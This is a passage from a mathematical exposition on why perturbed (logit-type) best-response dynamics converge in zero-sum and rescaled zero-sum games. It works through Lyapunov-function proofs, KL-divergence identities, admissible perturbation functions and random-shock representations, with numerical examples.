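The derivative of p looks like trouble, since p may have no formula. But p maximises z·Ay + τv(z) over mixed strategies z, so this expression has zero slope at p in every direction that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. In symbols,

(Ay + τ∇v(p))·ξ = 0 for every vector ξ whose entries add up to zero.

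The entries of p always add up to 1, so the entries of ṗ add up to zero. The first term therefore vanishes and only p·Aẏ remains. This is an instance of the envelope theorem. When a problem changes slightly, the resulting shift in the maximiser has no first-order effect on the maximum.

The second part, π₁(x, y), changes at the rate

d/dt π₁(x, y) = (Ay + τ∇v(x))·(p − x) + x·Aẏ.

There is no such saving here, since x is usually not a maximiser. But p − x also has entries that add up to zero, so (Ay + τ∇v(p))·(p − x) = 0, and subtracting this from the first term removes Ay:

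(Ay + τ∇v(x))·(p − x) = τ(∇v(x) − ∇v(p))·(p − x).

Taking the second rate from the first and writing q − y for ẏ gives

V̇₁ = τ(∇v(p) − ∇v(x))·(p − x) + (p − x)·A(q − y).

The same steps for player 2, whose payoff has the opposite sign, give

V̇₂ = τ(∇v(q) − ∇v(y))·(q − y) − (p − x)·A(q − y).

The first term in each line comes from the player's own movement, and the cross term (p − x)·A(q − y) comes from the opponent's. As player 2 moves from y towards q, the payoffs of player 1's target p and current strategy x both change, and the cross term is the difference between the two changes. It can have either sign, so a player's shortfall can grow even while that player moves straight towards the best available strategy. In a zero-sum game the two cross terms are equal and opposite, and adding the lines leaves

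V̇ = τ(∇v(p) − ∇v(x))·(p − x) + τ(∇v(q) − ∇v(y))·(q − y).

Both remaining terms are negative or zero. For the first term, the slope of v along the straight line from x to p is ∇v(x)·(p − x) at x and ∇v(p)·(p − x) at p. The slope of a strictly concave function always decreases, so the slope at p is smaller unless x = p. V therefore falls at every state except the one where x = p and y = q.

In the worked example at the even mixtures, each player's own term is −0.0612. The cross term is −0.0750 for player 1 and +0.0750 for player 2. Player 1's shortfall therefore falls at rate 0.136, while player 2's rises at rate 0.014. Player 1 is shifting towards the first row, which makes player 2's first column worse. At this moment, that shift adds more to player 2's shortfall than player 2's own adjustment removes, but the sum of the two shortfalls still decreases at rate 0.1225.

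If player 2 had a different payoff matrix, the cross terms would generally leave a remainder whose sign the argument would not determine. In *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020) faced this difficulty in games that move between several states. The players estimate future payoffs separately, so their estimates need not sum to zero even though the true payoffs do. The proof therefore required a new Lyapunov function that allows for the discrepancy. In the one-population proof that Hofbauer published first, the cross term is ẋ·Aẋ. In a symmetric zero-sum game aᵢⱼ = −aⱼᵢ, so this term is zero without a second player's term to cancel it.

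The Lyapunov argument works for every τ > 0, unlike a simpler proof that requires the map from (x, y) to (p(y), q(x)) to bring any two points closer together by a fixed factor. When the map does this, convergence to a single rest point follows almost immediately. Faizal and colleagues note that this condition holds at high enough temperatures, but not at the low temperatures for which the Nash distribution approximates a Nash equilibrium. In the worked example, a change in one player's probability changes the opponent's target by at most 1.25/τ times as much, so the simpler proof works for τ above 1.25 but fails at τ = 1.

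### A sharper inequality

Both terms in V̇ carry a factor of τ, which might suggest that V hardly falls when the temperature is low. In fact V always falls at a rate of at least V itself:

V̇ ≤ −V.

The proof needs only one more use of concavity. With y fixed, π₁ is a concave function of player 1's strategy, so it lies on or below its tangent at x. At the point p this means that

π₁(p, y) ≤ π₁(x, y) + (Ay + τ∇v(x))·(p − x).

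Moving π₁(x, y) to the left turns that side into the shortfall V₁. The last term on the right is the one that appeared in the derivative, where it was equal to τ(∇v(x) − ∇v(p))·(p − x). So

V₁ ≤ −τ(∇v(p) − ∇v(x))·(p − x).

The right-hand side is the negative of player 1's own term in V̇, so that term is at most −V₁. Player 2's term is likewise at most −V₂, and adding the two bounds gives the inequality. At low temperatures the factor τ is small, but the difference in slopes is correspondingly large whenever the shortfall is substantial.

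The inequality implies that eᵗV never increases, since its derivative is eᵗ(V̇ + V). Hence

V(t) ≤ e⁻ᵗV(0),

where V(t) is the value of V at time t. The exponent does not depend on the temperature, the size of the game or the choice of v. How quickly the strategies themselves settle down is a further question, because the same value of V can correspond to different distances at different temperatures.

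Global asymptotic stability now follows. On any small closed curve (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) around the Nash distribution, V has a positive minimum c, and by convexity V is larger than c everywhere outside the curve. A path that starts inside the curve, where V is below c, can never cross it, because V would have to rise. So paths that start close enough to the Nash distribution stay close, which is stability. And since V goes to zero along every path, every path eventually enters the curve and stays inside, however small the curve is. Hofbauer and Hopkins prove that V falls, but not that it falls at this rate. That is enough for convergence, but it requires a general theorem about Lyapunov functions to rule out a path on which V levels off above zero.

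### The logit case

With entropy as the perturbation function, V is a familiar measure of the difference between probability distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution a to a distribution b is

KL(a‖b) = Σᵢ aᵢ log(aᵢ/bᵢ).

KL(a‖b) is the average amount by which the log of the true probability exceeds the log of the forecast probability when actions follow a and a forecaster predicts them with b. It is zero if a = b and positive otherwise, and it generally differs from KL(b‖a).

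Under logit choice (Ay)ᵢ = τ log pᵢ + c, with the same c for all actions, so any mixed strategy z has the perturbed payoff

z·Ay + τH(z) = c + τ Σᵢ zᵢ log pᵢ − τ Σᵢ zᵢ log zᵢ = c − τKL(z‖p).

At z = p this is c, and at z = x it is c − τKL(x‖p). Player 1's shortfall is the difference, τKL(x‖p). With the same calculation for player 2,

V(x, y) = τ[KL(x‖p(y)) + KL(y‖q(x))].

So V measures how far each player's strategy is from its current target. Faizal and colleagues prove this identity and use it to show that the Nash distribution is unique. They say that the identity depends crucially on the game being zero-sum. This is true for the function they start from, because it omits the players' current payoffs. If V is instead the sum of the full shortfalls, the identity holds in every two-player game. The sum of divergences is convex because the game is zero-sum.

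The rate of change also has an exact form. The gradient of entropy has entries −log pᵢ − 1, so player 1's own term in V̇ is

−τ Σᵢ (pᵢ − xᵢ)(log pᵢ − log xᵢ) = −τ[KL(x‖p) + KL(p‖x)].

Adding player 2's term gives

V̇ = −V − τ[KL(p‖x) + KL(q‖y)].

The bracket is the term that the inequality V̇ ≤ −V drops. At the even mixtures in the worked example, the bracket is 0.0606 and V is 0.0619, which add up to the rate of 0.1225 found earlier. V falls almost twice as fast at that point as the inequality guarantees, because the two versions of the divergence are nearly equal when the distributions are close together. Both formulas extend to other perturbation functions if we replace KL(x‖p) with the Bregman divergence of −v, which is the height at x of the tangent plane to v at p, minus v(x).

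V compares each strategy with a moving target, but it also limits the distance to the Nash distribution itself. Let (x̂, ŷ) be the Nash distribution. Then, for logit choice,

V(x, y) ≥ τ[KL(x‖x̂) + KL(y‖ŷ)].

To see why, consider G₂(x) − τH(x), the part of V that depends on x. It is lowest at x̂, where its slope is zero. G₂ is convex, so it lies on or above its tangent at x̂. The other term, −τH, lies above its tangent at x̂ by exactly τKL(x‖x̂). The slopes of the two tangents cancel, so moving from x̂ to x raises this part of V by at least τKL(x‖x̂). The same argument applies to y. In the worked example at the even mixtures, the right-hand side is about 0.025 and V is 0.062.

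### Starting points on the boundary

Differentiating V requires ∇v(x) to be finite, but ∇v(x) is not finite when x gives some action zero probability. Such starting points arise naturally, for example when a population has only ever used one action and x is therefore a corner of the simplex.

The dynamic leaves the boundary immediately. Let δ be the lowest probability that p(y) or q(x) gives to any action at any state. It is positive, because these probabilities are continuous and positive on a closed, bounded set. Each xᵢ then changes at a rate of at least δ − xᵢ, and so

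xᵢ(t) ≥ δ(1 − e⁻ᵗ).

After the start, all actions have positive probability, so the calculation of V̇ is valid. For logit choice with payoffs between −1 and 1, Chen and colleagues use 1/((k − 1)exp(2/τ) + 1) as a lower bound on each action's probability, where k is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. The bound shrinks very quickly as the temperature τ falls. In the worked example, the lower bound δ is 0.047 at τ = 1 and about 10⁻¹³ at τ = 0.1. The convergence proof only requires δ to be positive, but a discrete learning algorithm that must sample every action may take an extremely long time if δ is this small.

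With entropy, V is finite and continuous on the whole simplex, including its edges, so V(t) ≤ e⁻ᵗV(0) holds from any starting point. If both players in the worked example start by always choosing their first action, V starts at 3.10 when τ = 1. Nearly all of this is player 2's shortfall, since player 2 is losing 2 every round. The divergence KL(p‖x) is infinite at this corner, so V initially falls infinitely fast.

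Other perturbation functions, such as v(p) = Σᵢ log pᵢ, can make V itself infinite on the boundary. For these, the bound can start at time 1. By then every probability is at least 0.63δ, whatever the starting point, so V is below some common limit M. From then on, V(t) ≤ M e⁻⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾. This also shows that convergence is uniform, meaning that for any desired closeness to the Nash distribution, a single waiting time is long enough for all starting points.

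Under the unperturbed best-response dynamic, by contrast, a path can remain on the boundary, because an unused action that is never a best response stays unused forever. Hofbauer and Sorin (2006) show in *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games* that an action already in use never disappears in finite time, since its probability falls no faster than e⁻ᵗ.

### Comparison with the unperturbed game

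V is a smoothed version of an older Lyapunov function. For the unperturbed dynamic, Harris (1998), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play*, used the duality gap, which in a zero-sum game is

W(x, y) = maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − minⱼ (x·A)ⱼ,

where (x·A)ⱼ is player 1's expected payoff when player 2 chooses column j. In matching pennies this is |1 − 2x₁| + |1 − 2y₁|, the function that Hofbauer and Sigmund use for that game.

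Sorin gives a short derivation of its rate of change. Let α be the best response that player 1 is moving towards and β the one that player 2 is moving towards, so that ẋ = α − x, ẏ = β − y and W = α·Ay − x·Aβ. By the envelope theorem, the movements of α and β have no first-order effect, so

Ẇ = α·A(β − y) − (α − x)·Aβ = −α·Ay + x·Aβ = −W.

The terms in α·Aβ cancel, much as the cross terms do in V̇. The gap shrinks at a rate exactly equal to its size.

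Hofbauer and Sorin extend this from matrix games to any continuous payoff function f(x, y) that is concave in x and convex in y. They define the gap as the highest value player 1 could reach against y minus the lowest value player 2 could force against x, and prove that it falls at a rate of at least its own size. Their theorem leads to V by another route. Take

f(x, y) = x·Ay + τv(x) − τv(y),

with v continuous on the whole simplex, as entropy is. Player 1's exact best response in this game is p(y) and player 2's is q(x), so its best-response dynamic is the perturbed dynamic of the original game. Its duality gap is

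[G₁(y) − τv(y)] − [τv(x) − G₂(x)],

which is V.

Their proof also shows where the equality is lost. The highest value player 1 could reach changes at the slope of f(p, ·) from y in the direction of q. Because f is convex in y, this slope is at most f(p, q) − f(p, y). In the same way, the lowest value player 2 could force changes at a rate of at least f(p, q) − f(x, q). Subtracting gives

V̇ ≤ f(x, q) − f(p, y) = −V.

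If f is linear in each player's strategy, as in Harris's case, both steps are equalities. The curvature of the perturbation function can only make V fall faster.

Hofbauer and Sorin also use this inequality to prove the minimax theorem from the dynamic. The gap goes to zero along any path, so its minimum is zero. The highest payoff player 1 can guarantee therefore equals the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. For the perturbed game, the same reasoning proves that a Nash distribution exists, without relying on Brouwer's theorem.

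The two functions are close at low temperatures. For logit choice they differ by at most τ(log n + log m). This is because G₁ exceeds player 1's highest unperturbed payoff by 0 to τ log n, G₂ exceeds player 2's by 0 to τ log m, and the two entropy terms that V subtracts lie within the same limits. At higher temperatures the difference is substantial. Here are some values for the worked example at τ = 1, where V̇ is the rate of change under the perturbed dynamic.

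| State (x₁, y₁) | V | V̇ | Duality gap W |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4), the Nash equilibrium | 0.040 | −0.081 | 0 |
| (0.489, 0.391), the Nash distribution | 0 | 0 | 0.195 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.062 | −0.122 | 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.230 | −2.660 | 1.6 |

Each function is zero at the rest point of its own dynamic and positive at the other dynamic's rest point. A path of the perturbed dynamic that starts at the Nash equilibrium moves away from it, so W rises from 0 to 0.195 as V falls from 0.040 to 0. The older function, W, therefore cannot prove convergence for the perturbed dynamic, though it can for the unperturbed one.

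Faizal and colleagues use a third function that lies between these two. They keep the smoothed maxima but do not subtract the entropies of the current strategies, which leaves S(x, y) = G₁(y) + G₂(x). By the envelope theorem, its rate of change is

Ṡ = p·A(q − y) − (p − x)·Aq = −S + τ[H(p) + H(q)].

S therefore falls whenever it is above τ(log n + log m), but it may rise when it is below that level. Its minimum is also not at the Nash distribution. In the worked example at τ = 1, S reaches its minimum of 1.346 at x₁ = 0.481 and y₁ = 0.319, but equals 1.362 at the Nash distribution. So S can be used to prove that paths reach states with a small duality gap if τ is small, but not that they converge to the Nash distribution.

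The reason for using S is its curvature. The entropy terms make V bend more and more sharply near the edge of the simplex, and at the smallest probabilities that logit choice allows, V's curvature grows exponentially as the temperature falls. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the curvature of S is at most k²/τ, where k is again the larger number of actions. Curvature doesn't affect a path in continuous time, but an algorithm that moves in discrete steps can overshoot, and the curvature determines how much each step can add to the function.

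## Which perturbations does the proof allow?

The curvature of V depends heavily on the perturbation function, but the proof that V falls needs only two conditions on v. Hofbauer and Hopkins state them for the interior of the simplex, where every action has positive probability:

1. The second derivative of v is negative definite along the simplex: ξ·v″(p)ξ < 0 for every nonzero vector ξ whose entries add up to zero.
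2. The gradient of v grows without bound as p approaches the boundary.

Hofbauer and Sandholm call a function with these properties admissible, with the sign reversed because they work with costs.

The first condition implies that v is strictly concave, which makes p(y) unique and V strictly convex, and makes V fall. The condition is slightly stronger than strict concavity, and the extra strength makes p smooth. A small change in the payoffs changes p by Q/τ times that change, where Q is the inverse of −v″ on the vectors whose entries sum to zero. Where v″ vanishes, this inverse does not exist. For example, with two actions and v(p) = −Σᵢ(pᵢ − ½)⁴, the first action's probability near a tie differs from ½ by an amount proportional to the cube root of the payoff difference, so the response is infinitely steep at the tie.

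The second condition, steepness at the boundary, keeps p(y) in the interior, so the first-order conditions for p hold as equalities. The calculation of V̇ relied on these equalities.

Entropy meets both conditions, and so does the logarithmic function Σᵢ log pᵢ, which John Harsanyi used in 1973. In *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models*, Lin, Yin and Liu (2026) describe another function that meets both, which they name after the Cauchy distribution, and a quadratic function that fails the second. The table gives the probability of choosing the worse of two actions under each function.

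| v(p) | Payoff gap 0.5τ | Payoff gap τ | Payoff gap 10τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ | 0.378 | 0.269 | 0.00005 |
| Logarithmic, Σ log pᵢ | 0.438 | 0.382 | 0.090 |
| Cauchy, (1/π) Σ log sin(πpᵢ) | 0.422 | 0.352 | 0.063 |
| Quadratic, −½ Σ pᵢ² | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling v has the same effect as doubling τ, so a given τ does not mean the same amount of noise in each row. Rescaling v does not remove the difference in the last column, however. The probability of a bad action falls exponentially as the gap grows under entropy, but only in inverse proportion to the gap under the logarithmic and Cauchy functions.

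### What survives without steepness

With the quadratic function, the perturbed best response is the point of the simplex closest to the vector of payoffs divided by τ. Lin and colleagues give it as

pᵢ = max{0, uᵢ/τ − λ},

where uᵢ is the expected payoff of action i and the threshold λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If three actions pay 1, 0.5 and 0 and τ = 1, then λ = 0.25 and the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Logit choice would give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

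Because p may now lie on the boundary, the first-order conditions can fail as equalities. The proof can do without them. Its first ingredient is that the highest perturbed payoff G₁(y) changes at rate p·Aẏ. Lin and colleagues show that this kind of envelope result needs only a unique maximiser, which strict concavity provides. The tangent inequality from the earlier proof of V̇ ≤ −V needs only concavity, so it still applies and gives

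V̇₁ ≤ −V₁ + (p − x)·A(q − y).

The cross term in Player 2's inequality has the opposite sign, so V̇ ≤ −V, as with entropy. Every path therefore still converges to a single rest point. The boundary needs no separate treatment because the gradient of the quadratic function is finite everywhere. When both targets are in the interior, V̇ is exactly −2V.

The location of the rest point depends on the perturbation function. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies has a third action, forfeiting, which loses 1 whatever player 2 does. With the quadratic function and any τ up to 2, player 1 never forfeits at the rest point and both players mix evenly between their other actions, so the rest point is exactly the Nash equilibrium. Under logit choice with τ = 1, player 1 forfeits 16% of the time. A pure equilibrium can also be a rest point under the quadratic function if each player's equilibrium action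 beats every alternative by at least τ.

The response is also less smooth. As an action's payoff falls, its probability falls linearly to zero and stays there, so p has a kink. Each starting point still has only one path, because the closest-point map never increases distances and p therefore cannot change abruptly. However, a linear approximation at the rest point may not exist. The choice probabilities also no longer have a positive lower bound. A population's use of a bad action still fades only like e⁻ᵗ, but a single player who follows this rule may stop trying the action altogether.

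### Players with different perturbations

The proof allows the two players to have different perturbations. Hofbauer and Hopkins use separate functions v₁ and v₂, and the temperatures can also differ. For example, one player could use entropy and the other the quadratic function. The proof still works because each player's own term in V̇ involves only that player's function and temperature, while the cross terms contain only the payoff matrix and still cancel.

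When temperatures are unequal, the noisier player can end up closer to the equilibrium mixture than the other player. In the game A = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]] from the worked example, both players choose their first action with probability 0.4 in equilibrium. With logit choice at τ = 1 for both, the Nash distribution is (0.489, 0.391). If player 2's temperature falls to 0.1 and player 1's stays at 1, it becomes (0.414, 0.331). Player 2 now reacts so sharply to payoff differences that player 1's probability must stay near 0.4 for player 2 to mix at all. Player 1 reacts weakly, so even choosing the first action 41% of the time requires a substantial payoff difference, which arises only if player 2's mixture moves away from equilibrium.

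### Random shocks to payoffs

In Fudenberg and Kreps's original model there is no function v. Before each choice, player 1 sees a random shock εᵢ to the payoff of each action i and picks the action with the highest uᵢ + εᵢ. An observer who does not see the shocks can only give the probabilities

Cᵢ(u) = P(uᵢ + εᵢ is the highest),

and the perturbed best response is p(y) = C(Ay). For most distributions these probabilities are integrals with no closed form, and they do not suggest any particular Lyapunov function.

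Theorem 2.1 of Hofbauer and Sandholm shows that some admissible perturbation function gives exactly the same choice probabilities as the shocks. The result holds if the shocks have a strictly positive density on the whole of n-dimensional space, their distribution does not depend on u, and C is continuously differentiable. The shocks may be correlated and may have different distributions for different actions. If they are independent and each has a bounded density, C is continuously differentiable.

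The proof starts with the effect of one action's payoff on the probability of another. If uⱼ rises by a small amount h, action i loses the cases in which it was the best action and j was less than h behind. The probability of these cases is approximately h times tᵢⱼ, the density of an exact tie between i and j for first place. If uᵢ rises by h instead, j loses the same amount, because a tie between i and j is also a tie between j and i. So

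∂Cᵢ/∂uⱼ = ∂Cⱼ/∂uᵢ = −tᵢⱼ < 0,

and the derivative matrix DC is symmetric. Raising all payoffs equally changes no choices, so each row of DC adds up to zero. For any vector z, it follows that

z·DC z = Σ tᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions. This is positive unless all entries of z are equal.

A vector field with a symmetric derivative matrix is the gradient of some function W, called its potential. If the shocks have finite means, W(u) is the expected value of the highest uᵢ + εᵢ. Raising uᵢ slightly benefits the player only when action i is chosen, so W rises at rate Cᵢ. The formula for z·DC z shows that W is convex, and strictly convex among payoff vectors whose entries sum to zero.

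The last step is a Legendre transform, which turns a convex function of payoffs into a convex function of probabilities:

c(p) = max over u of [p·u − W(u)],

with the entries of u adding up to zero. By convex duality, the same operation recovers W from c:

W(u) = max over p of [p·u − c(p)].

The maximising p is the gradient of W, which is C(u). So a player who maximises p·u + τv(p) with τv = −c chooses with the same probabilities as the player with random shocks.

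Both conditions on v follow. The second derivative of c is the inverse of DC, so it is positive definite. The gradient of c at p is the payoff vector that produces the choice probabilities p. Because the shocks can take any value, an action's probability gets close to zero only when the payoff gap is very large, so the gradient is unbounded near the boundary.

The assumption that shocks can be arbitrarily large is stronger than any one game requires. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005) point out that payoff differences within a game are bounded, so some shocks with bounded support give the same choice probabilities as unbounded shocks at every payoff vector that can occur. If the bounds on the shocks are too narrow, some choice probabilities reach zero. With two actions, shocks whose difference is uniform between −τ and τ produce exactly the quadratic rule.

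### Finding v from the shocks

The extreme-value distribution leads to logit choice and makes it possible to carry out every step by hand. Let each shock independently have the distribution function

F(ε) = exp(−exp(−ε/τ − γ)),

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant and gives the shocks a mean of zero. Their standard deviation is about 1.28τ, so the temperature τ directly measures the size of the shocks.

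The total payoff of action j is below s with probability F(s − uⱼ) = exp(−exp(uⱼ/τ) exp(−s/τ − γ)). Multiplying these probabilities over all actions gives the distribution of the highest total payoff,

exp(−S exp(−s/τ − γ)), where S = Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

This is the original distribution shifted up by τ log S, so W(u) = τ log S. The derivative of W with respect to uᵢ is exp(uᵢ/τ)/S, the logit probability. To find c, solve pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ)/S for the payoffs, which gives uᵢ = τ log pᵢ + τ log S. Then

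p·u − W(u) = τ Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

and v is entropy.

The two-action case is simpler because only the payoff difference d matters. The probability of the first action is the distribution function of the difference between the shocks, evaluated at d. If the shock difference is normal with standard deviation τ, this probability is p₁ = Φ(d/τ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The first-order condition d + τv′(p₁) = 0 then requires v′(p₁) = −Φ⁻¹(p₁). The solution is v(p₁) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁)), where φ is the standard normal density. Like entropy, this function is zero at p₁ = 0 and p₁ = 1 and peaks at p₁ = 1/2.

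The converse also holds when there are two actions. Feng, Li and Wang (2015) prove in *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* that every choice rule generated by a deterministic perturbation can then also be generated by random shocks. All four rows of the earlier table can therefore be interpreted in terms of shocks. With three or more actions, some choice rules generated by deterministic perturbations cannot be generated by random shocks.

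### Perturbations that no shocks can produce

The logarithmic function is the standard counterexample. Maximising p·u + τ Σ log pᵢ gives

pᵢ = τ/(c − uᵢ),

where the number c is larger than every payoff and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Proposition 2.2 of Hofbauer and Sandholm states that no distribution of shocks produces this rule when there are four or more actions. (The 2004 preprint of Hofbauer and Hopkins's paper says five or more, but the proof already works for four.)

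The proof looks at how three actions i, j and k interact. With random shocks, a rise in uⱼ takes from i the cases in which i and j are nearly tied for first place. If uₖ is higher, k already wins some of those cases, so j takes less from i. The second derivative ∂²Cᵢ/∂uⱼ∂uₖ must therefore be positive. For the logarithmic rule, this derivative has the same sign as

pᵢ + pⱼ + pₖ − (Σ pₗ³)/(Σ pₗ²),

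with the sums running over all actions. Suppose that the three actions have probability 0.1 each and a fourth has 0.7. The first three terms add up to 0.3 and the fraction is 0.67, so the derivative is negative, which is impossible with random shocks. With only three actions in total, the probabilities add up to 1 and the fraction is always below 1, so the argument finds no contradiction.

In general, a choice rule C can come from shocks with positive density only if its first derivatives ∂Cᵢ/∂uⱼ are negative, its second derivatives ∂²Cᵢ/∂uⱼ∂uₖ are positive, its third are negative, and so on up to order n − 1, where the actions in each derivative are distinct. The Williams-Daly-Zachary theorem shows that these signs are also sufficient, provided that DC has the properties in the proof above and every interior mixture is the response to some payoff vector. A rule that comes from a deterministic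 perturbation has to satisfy only these provisos, not the sign conditions. The logarithmic rule with three actions satisfies all the conditions, so it does come from shocks, and four is the smallest number of actions for which it does not.

The sign of the first derivative shows whether a better payoff for one action makes another more or less likely. Under random shocks, every other action becomes less likely. Feng and colleagues call such actions substitutes, and they show that deterministic perturbations also allow complements, where another action becomes more likely. They argue that this is reasonable when two options share a feature, such as a brand, that affects how people rate both.

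It takes little to construct an example. Suppose a player with three actions finds it costly to use the first two in unequal proportions:

v(p) = H(p) − 6(p₁ − p₂)²,

where H is entropy. This function is admissible. If all payoffs are equal and τ = 1, raising the first action's payoff by 0.1 raises its probability by about 0.007 and the second action's by about 0.004, while the third loses about 0.011. No random shocks could cause this, but the Lyapunov proof covers it without any change. So in zero-sum games the deterministic class simply gives a more general theorem, although the choice between the two classes does affect what one can prove about instability in other games.

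### Choice rules without a potential

Some plausible choice rules belong to neither class. One family gives each action a weight that depends on its own payoff:

Cᵢ(u) = w(uᵢ)/Σⱼ w(uⱼ),

where w is positive and increasing. Logit choice is the case w(u) = exp(u/τ). Proposition 2.3 of Hofbauer and Sandholm shows that it is the only rule of this form that comes from random shocks or from an admissible perturbation function. For two different actions,

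∂Cᵢ/∂uⱼ = −w(uᵢ)w′(uⱼ)/(Σₖ w(uₖ))².

The matrix is symmetric only if w′/w is the same at every payoff, which makes w exponential. Suppose instead that there are two actions, with payoffs 3 and 1, and that each is chosen with probability proportional to its payoff. Raising the lower payoff by a small h reduces the other action's probability by about 3h/16, while raising the higher payoff by h reduces the other's by only about h/16.

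Without symmetry there is no potential W, and so no v or V, but the dynamic may still converge. In matching pennies, the dynamic has a single rest point under any smooth weighted rule. It shrinks every area in the square of pairs (x₁, y₁) at a constant rate, which rules out cycles, so all paths converge to the rest point. This argument is not available when there are more actions.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, explain what symmetry contributes in single-population rock-paper-scissors. They call a rule integrable if it is the gradient of a potential, as every perturbed best response is. In this game the payoff vector is always perpendicular to the line from the current state x to the equilibrium x*, so following the payoffs moves the state around x*, neither towards it nor away. For an integrable rule with target p, the vector p − x* may point outwards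 at some states and inwards at others, but its outward component averages zero over any circle around x*. Since ẋ = p − x, the average motion over the circle is inwards, at a speed equal to the radius.

A small change to logit choice removes this guarantee. Suppose each player applies the logit formula to uᵢ − k·uⱼ instead of uᵢ, where j is the action that i beats and k > 0. The rule is smooth, gives every action positive probability and still has a rest point at the even mixture. But the outward component of p − x* on a small circle is now k/(2τ) times the radius, so the net motion is outwards when k > 2τ. The two-player dynamic has the same threshold. At τ = 0.1, for example, any k above 0.2 makes the rest point unstable, although the game is still zero-sum.

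Hofbauer and Sandholm's own example fails for the same reason, although it is not a perturbed best response. Members of a population switch to an action at a rate that depends on how far its payoff exceeds the population average. They almost stop switching to it when the action it beats earns more than a small amount ε above the average. The population always moves in a direction positively correlated with payoffs, which would be enough for convergence in games where everyone has the same interests. But in rock-paper-scissors with ε below 0.1, it ends up in a cycle from many starting points.

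Perturbations that depend on the opponent's strategy also fall outside the argument. They arise, for instance, if payoff shocks become larger when more is at stake, which Theorem 2.1 excludes by requiring a fixed distribution. If player 1's function is v(p, y), then V̇₁ gains the term

τ[∇ᵧv(p, y) − ∇ᵧv(x, y)]·(q − y),

where ∇ᵧ is the gradient with respect to y. Any part of v that depends on y alone cancels, as it should, because it does not affect player 1's choices. The rest has no counterpart in V̇₂ and can have either sign. G₁ may also stop being convex in y, in which case the proof no longer rules out several rest points. By contrast, a temperature that differs from one game to another, as in the experimental estimates, causes no difficulty as long as it stays fixed within each game.

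## For which games beyond strict zero-sum does the proof hold?

The Lyapunov proof uses the zero-sum condition to show that V is convex, because the players' current payoffs cancel in the sum of the two shortfalls, and to remove the cross terms from V̇. If V is convex and the cross terms vanish for some other reason, the game still has a single Nash distribution that attracts every path.

### Rescaled zero-sum games

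Let B be player 2's payoff matrix, where player 2 receives bᵢⱼ if the players choose row i and column j. In a zero-sum game, B = −A. A game is a rescaled zero-sum game if it becomes zero-sum after we multiply each player's payoffs by a positive constant and add terms that depend only on the opponent's action.

Lemma 3.1 of Hofbauer and Hopkins gives a test that does not require guessing the constants. Take any two vectors ξ and η, with n and m entries, whose entries each add up to zero. The game is a rescaled zero-sum game exactly when some negative number c satisfies

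ξ·Bη = c ξ·Aη for all such ξ and η.

These vectors are the directions in which the mixed strategies can move. The entries of ξ and of η each sum to zero, so payoff terms that depend only on the row or only on the column contribute nothing to ξ·Aη. Only the interaction between the two players' actions remains, and the test requires the interaction terms in the two players' payoffs to be exact opposites, up to scale.

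One can test a game by computing aᵢⱼ − aᵢ₁ − a₁ⱼ + a₁₁ for every row and column after the first, doing the same for B, and checking that player 2's numbers are c times player 1's. With three actions each, there are four numbers per player, so the test imposes three equations. A three-by-three game with randomly drawn payoffs therefore passes with probability zero.

Some economically important games pass the test. Suppose two firms compete for a contract worth w₁ to one and w₂ to the other, and each pays for its own effort whether it wins or not. The game is not zero-sum, because both firms spend money and they may value the contract differently. But each firm's cost depends only on its own effort, so the costs drop out of the test. The winning probabilities add to 1, so any change in them that helps one firm hurts the other in a fixed proportion, and c = −w₂/w₁. Ewerhart and Valkanova (2019),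 in *Fictitious Play in Networks*, call such games conflicts. Their examples include all-pay auctions and Colonel Blotto games, in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields.

### Weighting player 2's shortfall

With a general matrix B, the earlier calculation gives the cross term (p − x)·A(q − y) in V̇₁ and (p − x)·B(q − y) in V̇₂. The entries of p − x and q − y add up to zero, so the test applies to them, and player 2's cross term is c times player 1's. The two terms no longer cancel in V₁ + V₂, but they do cancel in

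V = V₁ + hV₂, with h = −1/c.

Hofbauer and Hopkins use this function, which is still strictly convex. The current payoffs now contribute −x·(A + hB)y. By the test, every entry of A + hB is a row term plus a column term, so this contribution is linear in x and y and does not affect convexity. The inequality V̇ ≤ −V also still holds, because each player's own term is at most minus that player's shortfall, and multiplying both by h preserves this.

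The 90-cent version of matching pennies from the Caltech experiments is a good example. In units of ten cents, with rows up and down and columns left and right, the payoffs are

A = [[9, 0], [0, 1]],  B = [[0, 1], [1, 0]].

The players' payoffs add up to 9 in one cell and 1 in the others. A two-by-two game has one interaction number per player, which is 9 + 1 = 10 for player 1 and −1 − 1 = −2 for player 2. So c = −1/5 and h = 5. To convert this into a zero-sum game, we multiply player 2's payoffs by 5 and then subtract 4 from them when player 1 chooses up. We also subtract 5 from player 1's payoffs when player 2 chooses left, and 1 when player 2 chooses right. Player 1's matrix becomes [[4, −1], [−5, 0]], and player 2's is its negative.

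Without the weight, the sum of the shortfalls can rise, so it is not a Lyapunov function for this game. Suppose players use logit choice with τ = 0.66, or 6.6 cents, and player 1 chooses up 30% of the time while player 2 chooses left 20% of the time. Player 1's shortfall then rises at rate 1.51 and player 2's falls at rate 1.05, so the plain sum rises at rate 0.46. With player 2's shortfall weighted by 5, the sum falls at rate 3.75.

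### Why rescaling moves the Nash distribution

Rescaling does not change best responses or Nash equilibria. A term that depends only on the opponent's action cancels out of the difference between a player's payoffs from any two actions, and a positive multiplier does not change the sign of that difference.

The added terms do not affect perturbed best responses either, but the multipliers do, because they change the ratio of payoffs to temperature. At τ = 0.66, the logit Nash distribution is 62% up and 87% right in the zero-sum version of the 90-cent game, compared with 89% up and 76% right under the original payoffs.

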